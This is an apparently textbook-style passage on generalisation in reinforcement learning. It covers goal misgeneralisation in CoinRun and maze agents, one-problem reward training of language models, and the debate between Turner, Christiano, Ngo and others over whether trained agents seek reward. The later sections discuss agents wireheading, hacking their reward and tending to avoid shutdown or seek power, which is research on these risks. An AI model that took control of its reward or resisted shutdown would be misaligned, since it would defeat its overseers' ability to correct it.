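Something similar may happen in real games. A tester can sample actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, a digging game from Procgen, Keshari found that the same networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action. Random play scored 1.17. Keshari suspects that the agent gets stuck repeating a failed sequence of moves, though the experiments don't isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, researchers can reach opposite conclusions about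 whether an agent generalises, depending on how they choose its test actions.

### Training several policies to agree

Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a remedy, LEEP, which trains four policies at once. Each gets its own random selection of the training levels, so the selections overlap but differ. The policies earn rewards as usual but pay a penalty for disagreeing with a combined policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

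The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives to each action, then rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if one policy gives "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8, combining these two gives 0.53 and 0.47. The combined policy strongly favors one action when the policies agree on it and spreads probability across several when they disagree, which is useful for an agent that might otherwise repeat a mistake.

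With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With 50 Maze levels, PPO's score fell below that of random play, but LEEP's did not. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO on Maze, but by less than LEEP did.

LEEP's training scores matched or exceeded PPO's, so in these games an agent could generalise better without giving up any reward on its training levels. The zookeeper example shows how a specialised policy can earn strictly more training reward, but the Procgen results look more like ties, or like runs in which PPO hadn't found the best policy for its own levels.

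### A coin that never moves

The coin lies at the far right of every CoinRun level, old or new, so an agent that just runs to the right does as well as one that looks for the coin. The high scores on new levels therefore don't show whether an agent learned to look for the coin or just to run right, and testing it on more levels of the same kind wouldn't either.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as any Procgen game had needed to close the gap. In every training level, the coin was next to the wall at the right end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*: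 the agent stays competent in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one that earned the reward.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later replicated the experiment in *CoinRun*, a paper that mainly presents their company's proprietary remedy. They trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, since a character running through a level often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage could come from dying less often. In one level, it reached the end and kept jumping against the wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

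Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it. So the coin may have influenced their agent's behaviour, but not much.

PPO trains a second output, the *critic*, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's prediction was much higher near the end, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. In place of the coin, the critic had learned to respond to the wall, while the part of the system that chooses actions had learned to go right.

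### Neither lookup nor the intended goal

The agents got through levels they had never seen, with the obstacles in new places, so they can't have been replaying a stored list of moves. When the coin moved, they carried on as before, so they weren't pursuing the coin either. Training had given them a general skill but tied it to the wrong feature of the levels.

It is harder to tell whether the agents had a goal of their own. A goal of getting as far right as possible would explain what they did, but so would a habit of moving right and jumping when something is in the way. A level where the agent must first go left to get further right would help distinguish the two.

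Mazes offer better evidence, because an agent can't get through a new maze by always moving in the same direction. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents found their way through new mazes to that corner. The agents were apparently choosing routes to a place, even though the cheese was no longer there.

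The researchers also propose a way to measure the difference. They compare how well an observed path fits an agent heading for some location with how well it fits a fixed set of reactions. On a simple grid, their method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to paths that led to the goal's old location, and 7% to paths that relied on one memorised route. However, they generated these paths from explicit rules rather than trained networks, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

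A substitute goal can form even when nothing in the level has a fixed position. In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents made detours to collect keys they didn't need.

### What decides between two goals that earn the same reward

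If the coin is at the end of every training level, seeking the coin and running right score equally on the training objective. More training steps can make the agent faster or better at avoiding enemies, but which of the two behaviours it learns depends on implicit bias and is hard to predict. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line and then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, the agents generalised by colour and chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases.

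In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Their agents trained for 3 million steps to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, with a new maze in every episode. Some then trained for another 3 million steps with a different target. In the tests, each of 108 agents faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

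The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores determined how likely the agent was to prefer one object to the other. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The training mazes in these runs contained only one object at a time, so the agents had never needed to prefer one object to another to earn reward.

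Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for colours or shapes that the second target lacked. But the second stage lasted only 3 million steps, so the experiment can't show whether the old preferences would eventually fade.

### What more training could correct

Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when 2% of training levels had it in a random place. If an agent that runs right gets a moved coin 55% of the time by accident, it misses 45% of the coins in those levels, or 0.9% of all the coins in training. That small difference in reward was evidently enough for PPO to learn from. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere.

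A small difference in reward can still go uncorrected if training stops too early. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse this case. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the substitute goal perfectly there and still fall short on the true one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere can lose at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and

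$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then it can end with such a policy. Suppose one level in 1,000 is distinguishing and training stops within 1% of the best score. An agent that always pursues the substitute goal would pass. If it loses half the possible return in each distinguishing level, its total loss is 0.0005, so training would have to get closer than that to the optimum to exclude it. With no distinguishing levels, even a perfect optimiser couldn't exclude it.

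The theorem shows which policies can survive training, but the researchers make no claim about which one a particular method will find. Unlimited training should in principle remove a policy that loses even a little reward. But with a fixed list of levels, an agent can recover that reward without learning to seek the coin. If the coin has moved in only one level out of 100,000, the agent could memorise that level and run right in all the others, just as a model might learn addition and memorise one miscopied sum. If the coin has moved in 2,000 levels, seeking it is probably easier to learn than 2,000 exceptions.

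Agents can also keep a substitute goal when it loses them more than a tiny amount of reward. In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear, which made going straight to the corner less and less rewarding. The agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Location was still useful because the cheese was always somewhere near the corner.

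Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest choosing training levels by *regret*, the difference between the agent's return in a level and the best possible return there. If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the method selects them more often. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible can't misgeneralise in this way on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than random sampling, but sometimes still produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. The method also needs some levels where the intended and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, and the reward in those levels must be correct, so it couldn't help an agent if every available level had the coin at the end.

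## A language model trained by reinforcement on one maths problem

The game-playing agents started from random parameters and learned everything they could do from their training levels, but a pretrained language model already has many abilities when reinforcement learning begins. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on a single maths problem, the smallest possible fixed environment, for up to 2,000 steps. Its average score on other maths problems doubled.

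### Scoring solutions against each other

The method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes a solution, and a program compares the final answer with a stored one, without checking the reasoning. The reward is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

Wang and colleagues mainly used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several solutions to the same problem and compares their rewards. If solution $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

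$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The update makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and solutions with negative ones less likely. For groups of eight, the advantages are:

| Correct solutions | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
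| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is *reward saturation* when all eight are correct: there is no difference in reward to learn from.

The loss also contained a small penalty for drifting from the original model (the KL penalty), weight decay, and an *entropy bonus*, which favours spreading probability over many possible next tokens. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and eight solutions per copy, a total of 1,024 solutions.

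### A problem the model could nearly solve

In the first problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The question is what speed gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The first set of numbers gives a constant of 1/256, so the cube of the speed is 2,048 and the speed is about 12.7. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

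The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text. Before any reinforcement learning, it usually got as far as the cube root, and 57.8% of its 128 sampled answers were 12.7 or 12.70, while 6.3% were 12.8. Training rewarded 12.8, which is less accurate than the model's usual answer. This made little difference to the best score on MATH500, which was 74.8% with 12.8 as the stored answer and 73.4% with 12.7.

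Wang and colleagues found this problem by training on 1,209 problems and choosing the one on which the model's success rate varied most. They also tried a geometry problem about a circle and a line, which gave the best single-problem result.

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Wind problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Geometry problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
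| Both | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| All 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Each model's scores come from the saved version with the best average on these same tests, so they are somewhat inflated. The choice of problem wasn't critical. Of 14 problems tried one at a time, 12 raised the best MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The other two had a wrong stored answer or were too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on them.

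In other models, training on one problem came less close to matching training on all 1,209. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, rose from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem and to 49.1% with the full set. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.5 points from the wind problem and 2.3 from the full set.

### After the training problem is solved

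Accuracy on the training problem came close to 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising. Wang and colleagues call this *post-saturation generalisation*. Training on the wind problem raised the average test score by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and training on the geometry problem raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. When the model trained on all 1,209 problems, test scores began to fall before training accuracy had levelled off, so the effect did not appear.

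Most of the improvement came early, however. These are the MATH500 scores during training on the wind problem:

| Step | 0 | 20 | 60 | 500 | 1,300 | 1,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 69.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 74.0% |

The model gained 33.8 points in the first 60 steps and 4.2 points, or 21 questions, in the next 1,800.

The model's solutions to the wind problem grew longer and more varied around step 1,300. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million sampled solutions, they began to turn into gibberish. By step 1,860, they were a jumble of languages and computer code with the correct calculation mixed in. Yet at that step, the model scored 74.0% on MATH500, and its solutions there were still readable.

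Overfitting and generalisation can coexist like this because training can drastically change what a language model writes after one prompt and have much less effect on what it writes after others. On the wind problem, a clear solution and a page of gibberish ending in 12.8 earn the same reward. The entropy bonus favours the more random text, and the KL penalty was probably too weak to prevent the gibberish. The model wasn't trained on the test problems, so training didn't push its solutions to them towards randomness.

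This may be a temporary stage. Llama's test scores began to fall before step 200 in almost every run, and the DeepSeek model's fell after about 100 steps on one problem. Two thousand steps are too few to show where the Qwen model would end up.

### Why this isn't grokking

Late improvement on test problems resembles grokking, so Wang and colleagues trained on the wind problem with different parts of the loss switched on.

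| Parts of the loss | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0% |
| Policy gradient only | 71.8% |
| Policy gradient and weight decay | 71.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8% |
| All of these and the entropy bonus | 74.8% |

(The first row is above 36.0% mainly because the training software saves the model in a different number format.) The policy gradient, the part of the loss that uses the rewards, accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the improvement isn't grokking, because grokking depends strongly on weight decay. Prieto and colleagues got networks to grok without weight decay, which weakens that argument. The timing is better evidence, because most of the improvement came before training accuracy levelled off, unlike in grokking.

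When nearly every answer is right, the policy gradient still has an effect, but it comes entirely from the few groups that contain a wrong answer. At 99.5% accuracy, about five of the 1,024 solutions in each step are wrong. Each usually falls in a group with seven correct ones, so its advantage is −2.65.

The entropy bonus keeps the model making such errors. Without it, test scores improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling solutions more randomly added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the bonus makes the model explore different ways of reasoning, while training on the problem removes those that lead to wrong answers.

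Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, provide some evidence that errors are important. They trained two Qwen3 models on about 4,300 problems that the models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised the smaller model's average on eight tests from 28.2% to 28.9%, and the larger one's from 35.8% to 38.7%. When each saturated group included two deliberately wrong solutions written by the model itself, the averages rose to 31.5% and 41.2%. Giving the correct solutions a positive advantage without including any wrong ones was less reliable, and one version lowered the larger model's average to 32.9%.

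Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found much less post-saturation generalisation in a later study, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on eight problems. Its MATH500 score rose by 29.7 points before the reward levelled off at step 302, and by at most 1.5 points afterwards. The objective they describe has no entropy bonus, which could explain the difference. They also counted the reward as saturated only when it reached 99% of its maximum, so some gains that Wang and colleagues would count as post-saturation came before this cut-off.

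### How much a reward for format can do

Twenty training steps with only the entropy bonus, and no reward, raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4%. The bonus encourages varied text but gives the model no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve those extra problems. With further training of this kind, its output became random and its score fell to zero.

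Wang and colleagues suspect that the bonus mainly corrected the format of the answers. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH500 responses had a final answer in the box that the marking program reads, and about 40% ended in repetition. To measure the effect of format, they rewarded any answer that the program could read, right or wrong. They also tried putting the wind problem and a solution in the prompt, without training the model.

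| Method | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Wind problem and solution in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Training on the wind problem, reward for format | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Training on the wind problem, reward for the answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |

The format reward reproduced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. But the improvement wasn't only from putting answers in boxes. A second language model, used to check for the right answer anywhere in a response, found it in 35.8% of responses before training and 74.6% at step 1,860. Part of the improvement probably came from finishing solutions instead of repeating the same text, much as some fine-tuned models improved by learning to finish.

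Format doesn't explain the last 5.8 points of the average score. The two trained models boxed their answers about equally often, but the one rewarded for the right answer solved more problems. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on only the hardest step, finding the cube root of 2,048. It averaged 30.0%, barely above the model rewarded for format, so the extra gain probably didn't come from skill at that step. They suggest that a longer problem leaves more room for different ways of reasoning.

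Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, it should at least beat putting examples in the prompt. Training on one problem does beat it, but only narrowly in the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model's average rose from 22.4% to 37.4% with the prompt and to 40.2% with training.

### Memorised tests and random rewards

MATH500 is a poor test of new ability in these models because some of its problems were probably in their pretraining text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from a benchmark published after the Qwen model.

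Contamination doesn't readily explain all the gains from one-problem training. On Minerva Math, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems, the Qwen model could complete only one question from memory. Training the smaller model on the wind problem raised its score on this set from 8.1% to 29.8%, while the format reward alone raised it to 22.1%. Neither format nor memorised questions readily explain the remaining 7.7 points, but that gain is only about 21 questions, and Wu and colleagues didn't check the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model for contamination.

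Another reason for caution is that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones.

GRPO can strengthen some habits over others even when rewards are random and so contain no information about which solutions are right. It limits how far an update can move a token's probability, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* shows that this *clipping* can amplify behaviour that was already common. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Qwen often writes code as part of its reasoning, and training with random rewards increased the share of solutions with code from about 65% to over 90%, according to Interconnects' commentary on the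 experiment, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains mainly to memorised test problems. They generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the pretraining text, and found that the model improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as rival explanations and describes the question as open. It reports that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

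These explanations differ on whether random rewards draw out memorised answers or useful habits of reasoning, but in either case the model already had them before the training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes random-reward training as a way to find abilities that a model has but doesn't normally use.

### What happens when the earlier training changes

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so Rahman and colleagues did more than compare them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum reward on eight maths problems by step 55. By then its MATH500 score had risen by 10.8 points, and it didn't improve further. According to a language model used as a judge, the reasoning in many of Llama's correct training responses didn't support the answer, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety wasn't why its score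 stopped improving.

The researchers then trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on long worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning on eight problems. The model now took longer to reach the maximum reward, and it improved substantially on new problems. A copy with the same mathematical pretraining, but fine-tuned on final solutions without the reasoning, failed to generalise from eight problems.

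This is the best evidence that earlier training determines whether training on a few problems leads to memorisation or to better general performance. It also makes it unlikely that one wind problem taught Qwen to reason. One-problem training mostly made existing abilities easier to use, though a smaller part of the gain may be a real improvement in reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar limit with logic puzzles. Training on one puzzle improved performance on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

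### Whether longer training adds ability

Reinforcement learning on many problems can have different results. A common test for new ability is *Pass@256*, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its Pass@256 is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92%. If training lowers its success rate to 0.1%, Pass@256 falls to 23%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while its MATH500 score stayed near 72%. On two harder tests, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model had lost some of its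 less common ways to solve problems outside the training set.

Chen and colleagues argue that this decline hides some new ability. Training made some problems solvable that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it made a larger number unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled solutions were wrong, making those solutions less likely, Pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests. A model that fails a problem 256 times might still solve it with more attempts, so even these gains may partly be rare successes becoming more common.

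The balance between problems gained and lost can also get worse with more training. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a set of olympiad problems. At step 30, it could solve 13 problems that the original model couldn't, but could no longer solve 22 that the original could. By step 300, the gains had shrunk to 5 and the losses had grown to 61.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies how a new behaviour gets established, using small models in an artificial world. Whether GRPO taught a model a new action depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to include one that succeeded using that action. When that number was near the threshold for learning the action, chance decided the result, so a single run could be misleading whether it succeeded or failed.

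## Whether a fully trained agent would have general goals

Agents trained on CoinRun got nearly every coin in training, then generally ignored the coin once researchers moved it. According to an influential argument in AI safety, reinforcement learning maximises reward, so an agent that trains long enough to finish learning should instead pursue reward itself, in training and everywhere else.

Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that if a reinforcement-learning agent has a final goal at all, "that goal remains constant: to maximize future reward". An agent that understood the world well enough would then be likely to take control of its own reward signal (*wireheading*). The AI safety researcher Alex Turner dismissed this as nonsense in *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* (2024), and readers argued about it at length in the comments.

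### The argument in four premises

1. If it runs long enough, a reinforcement-learning algorithm converges to a policy with the highest possible expected reward in training. *This needs full exploration and a fixed environment, and the standard proofs cover tables, not neural networks.*
2. Real training comes close enough to that limit for the limit to describe real agents. *This needs full exploration and a fixed environment in practice as well as in theory.*
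3. A policy with the highest reward chooses its actions because it expects them to bring reward. *Exploration and a fixed environment don't help here. Something has to rule out other policies with the same score.*
4. The policy keeps choosing this way in situations that training never contained. *This needs generalisation beyond training.*

If all four hold, the fully trained agent has a general goal, and the goal is reward.

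### Five policies in one corridor

Premises 1, 3 and 4 contain three separate claims: that the policy scores as well as possible in training, that it represents reward, and that it seeks reward in new situations. A very small environment is enough to distinguish them.

For example, an agent might be trained in a corridor of five squares. It always starts in the middle and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right-hand end in two moves. The right-hand end has a green door, and an arrow on the wall points to the end with the reward, which is always the right during training. After training, someone moves the reward to the left-hand end and turns the arrow to match, but leaves the door in place.

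| Policy | Reward in training | Predicts reward? | Reward after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays "right, right" | 1 | no | 0 |
| Walks to the green door | 1 | no | 0 |
| Plays "right, right" while predicting the reward correctly | 1 | yes | 0 |
| Follows the arrow | 1 | no | 1 |
| Predicts the reward at each end and walks to the higher one | 1 | yes | 1 |

All five policies have a perfect training score, so that score doesn't imply either of the other two claims. The third policy represents reward but doesn't seek it. PPO's critic similarly predicts reward without choosing the actions. The fourth policy gets the reward in the new situation without representing reward.

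All five earn the same reward in this corridor, so more episodes there can't separate them by reward. Weight decay or the optimiser's implicit bias could still favour one of them, but there is no obvious reason for either to favour the last, which is the most complex to implement.

Whether the agent in the fourth row counts as a reward optimiser depends on the definition. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) counts an agent as one if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. Other researchers require the agent to represent whatever grades it and to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The arrow-follower could meet the first definition in this corridor, but it doesn't meet the second.

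### What reward strengthens

Turner's case against premise 3 starts with how reward works in training. In methods such as PPO, a reward makes the actions before it more or less likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever produced that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and gripping it. They don't strengthen thoughts about the button, because those thoughts played no part in the robot's decisions.

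If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no obvious motive to press it. Pressing the button would train the robot to press it again, and a robot that cares about clearing rubbish would see that it would then clear less rubbish.

Turner argues that training that selects for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally strongly for reaching red objects. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for reward and so should produce agents that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

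Turner limits this argument to agents that learn a policy directly, without planning. A program that searches through future moves and scores them by the actual reward is a better candidate for premise 3. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong*, Turner doubted that even the game-playing program AlphaZero qualifies, because most of its strength comes from its learned evaluation of positions and it plays extremely well without search. One commenter replied that with enough search, such a program's choices converge on the true value of each move, whatever errors its neural network makes. Go programs of this kind will give up territory while ahead to make the win safer, because they are scored only on winning. In any case, designers build the pursuit of a score into a search program, so its behaviour is poor evidence that long training would make an agent pursue one.

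### Places the agent never goes

Premises 1 and 2 hold only if the agent tries everything. In the theorems for tables, a large reward anywhere eventually affects decisions everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1,000 that is 500 steps away is worth about 6.6 now, which is more than an immediate reward of 5. In Turner's example, an agent following the converged policy travels to the other side of the world to take a drug if the drug is rewarding enough.

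But the algorithm has to find the drug first. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so real agents won't explore that way, and the theorems don't apply to them "even a little".

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, strengthened this point in the comments. Early in training, completing the task and getting the reward go together, so an agent might come to want either. If it comes to want the task done, and by then understands its own training, it can avoid experiences that would change what it wants, much as a person can avoid an addictive drug without having tried it. Richard Ngo agreed, and added that incomplete exploration could leave an agent with goals other than reward even if it didn't deliberately avoid any experiences.

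Paul Christiano gave the best reply, arguing that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Incomplete exploration can preserve the task-focused agent only if reward and task completion match perfectly in practice, a condition he called extremely strong.

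Lukas Finnveden observed in the same thread that which of them is right depends a lot on when reward and the task diverge. If they diverge only when the agent seizes control of its reward, it may never reach that situation and so never learn from it. But if human raters constantly give slightly higher marks to answers that merely look good, almost every update contains evidence for pursuing the marks. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that regularisation could still favour the policy with slightly less reward.

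Christiano's argument has a further gap when the training material is fixed. An agent that wants to finish its tasks can recover the reward it loses to the grader's mistakes by memorising them, just as an agent can memorise a few CoinRun levels where the coin has moved. It would then have a perfect score too.

In later comments, Turner also questioned whether the limit means anything until someone specifies it. "Infinite data" could contain any mixture of situations, and the result may depend on whether the data or the training time goes to infinity first. A capable agent might also set its own learning rate to zero, which no convergence theorem allows for. Fixing the dataset or the list of levels resolves the first two problems, since only the number of steps then grows. But the claim then covers only that fixed material, while the argument's conclusion is about the whole world.

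### The cheat sheet

Turner had once defended studying the optimum. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power over it. For example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and pick one of three others. If the rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best outcome requires staying on in three cases out of four. Most reward functions therefore have an optimal policy that avoids shutdown.

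Ngo objected in an online exchange that thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided. Turner gave two reasons for doing it. First, researchers often use algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, at least in their table-based form. Second, anyone who thinks a design is unsafe at the optimum but safe along realistic training paths should have a strong argument for why. Turner compared the method to modelling a cow as a sphere, then adding whichever features of real cows turn out to matter.

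Ngo answered that almost none of the proofs cover agents with neural networks, and that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and require infinite compute. Ngo described an optimal table as "a cheat sheet" rather than skill at a task, though the two can look similar in very simple cases. Ngo compared Turner's idealization to modelling a cow with infinite weight, which would in effect be modelling a black hole.

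Ngo compared this reasoning to drawing conclusions about intelligence from a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a stored list of sensible conversations. Even with only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would have to cover $10^{60}$ conversations. The machine's replies would seem intelligent, but nobody could learn from it how people manage to talk.

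The comparison works less well for small fixed environments, where a lookup table is quite realistic. Two stored moves solve the corridor, and Kopiczko and colleagues' models memorised hundreds of long solutions almost word for word. But in these environments the optimum doesn't support premise 3, because the table scores perfectly and has no goals. In a large, open environment, the table is too big to store, so an agent has to learn something more compact. It may well learn to pursue goals, but it is then so far from the optimum that premise 2 fails. The argument from convergence needs an environment where both premises hold, which is hard to find.

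Turner reasonably answered that an idealised model can still support some predictions. Nobody can predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but it's safe to predict that he won't allow checkmate in two moves. Likewise, if most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, and even humans can see this, a much smarter agent will see it too. Ngo replied that the goals an agent learns may have little to do with the reward functions in the theorem. Perhaps neural networks easily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan. Agents could then do well on almost any reward function without seeking power as a means to an end.

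Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring the point had been a serious error. Turner still finds the power-seeking theorems interesting, but as results about agents that plan with goals of their own. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), starts from the premise that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal, and studies a range of ways to make decisions, including random ones. There can therefore be reason to worry about power-seeking even without the argument from convergence.

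### Who has to explain the difference

Turner no longer supports the second reason, the demand for a strong story, but a critical review of *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* makes the same demand. The reviewer notes that Bostrom had in mind a system that keeps learning as it acts and maximises long-term consequences, unlike a chatbot with a little reinforcement learning at the end. The reviewer grants that deep learning often converges to something short of the optimal policy, but argues that its designers aim for maximum reward. If a design is unsafe even when learning works perfectly, the reviewer argues, imperfect learning is unlikely to make it safe while leaving it highly capable.

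Another commenter thought this went too far, because two faults can cancel out. The highest reward might come from hacking the computer's memory, but the agent might never do this because it has learned to want something else. The commenter added that nobody should assume this will happen, but that a specific argument for it should be considered. The reviewer replied that avoiding one particular disaster doesn't select for the outcome people want, just as a rocket that misses the moon because of faulty navigation won't therefore land on Mars.

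This reply is strong as a rule about safety, and it holds even if the agent doesn't pursue reward. An agent that runs right, collects too many keys or pursues some other substitute goal has also failed to learn the intended one. But the reply is little help in predicting which goal the agent will have, or whether it will have one, and premises 3 and 4 are predictions of that kind.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

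In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a result that bears more closely on general agency. It depends on how many goals an agent can achieve, not on how long it has trained. The agent receives a goal as part of its input and acts in an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where it can always see which state it is in. If it comes close enough to the best possible success rate on a wide enough range of goals, including long ones, its choices reveal the probabilities that govern the environment. In that sense, the agent must contain a model of its world.

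The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose pushing a certain door opens it 30% of the time, and the agent will push it 100 times. The agent can aim for the door to open at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and its first move shows which it has chosen. The chance of at most 29 openings is 46%, and the chance of at most 30 is 55%. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than" when $k$ is 29 and "at most" when $k$ is 30. An observer who sees this switch can conclude that the door opens about 30% of the time. Longer goals give a finer estimate. For a given level of competence, the bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal's length.

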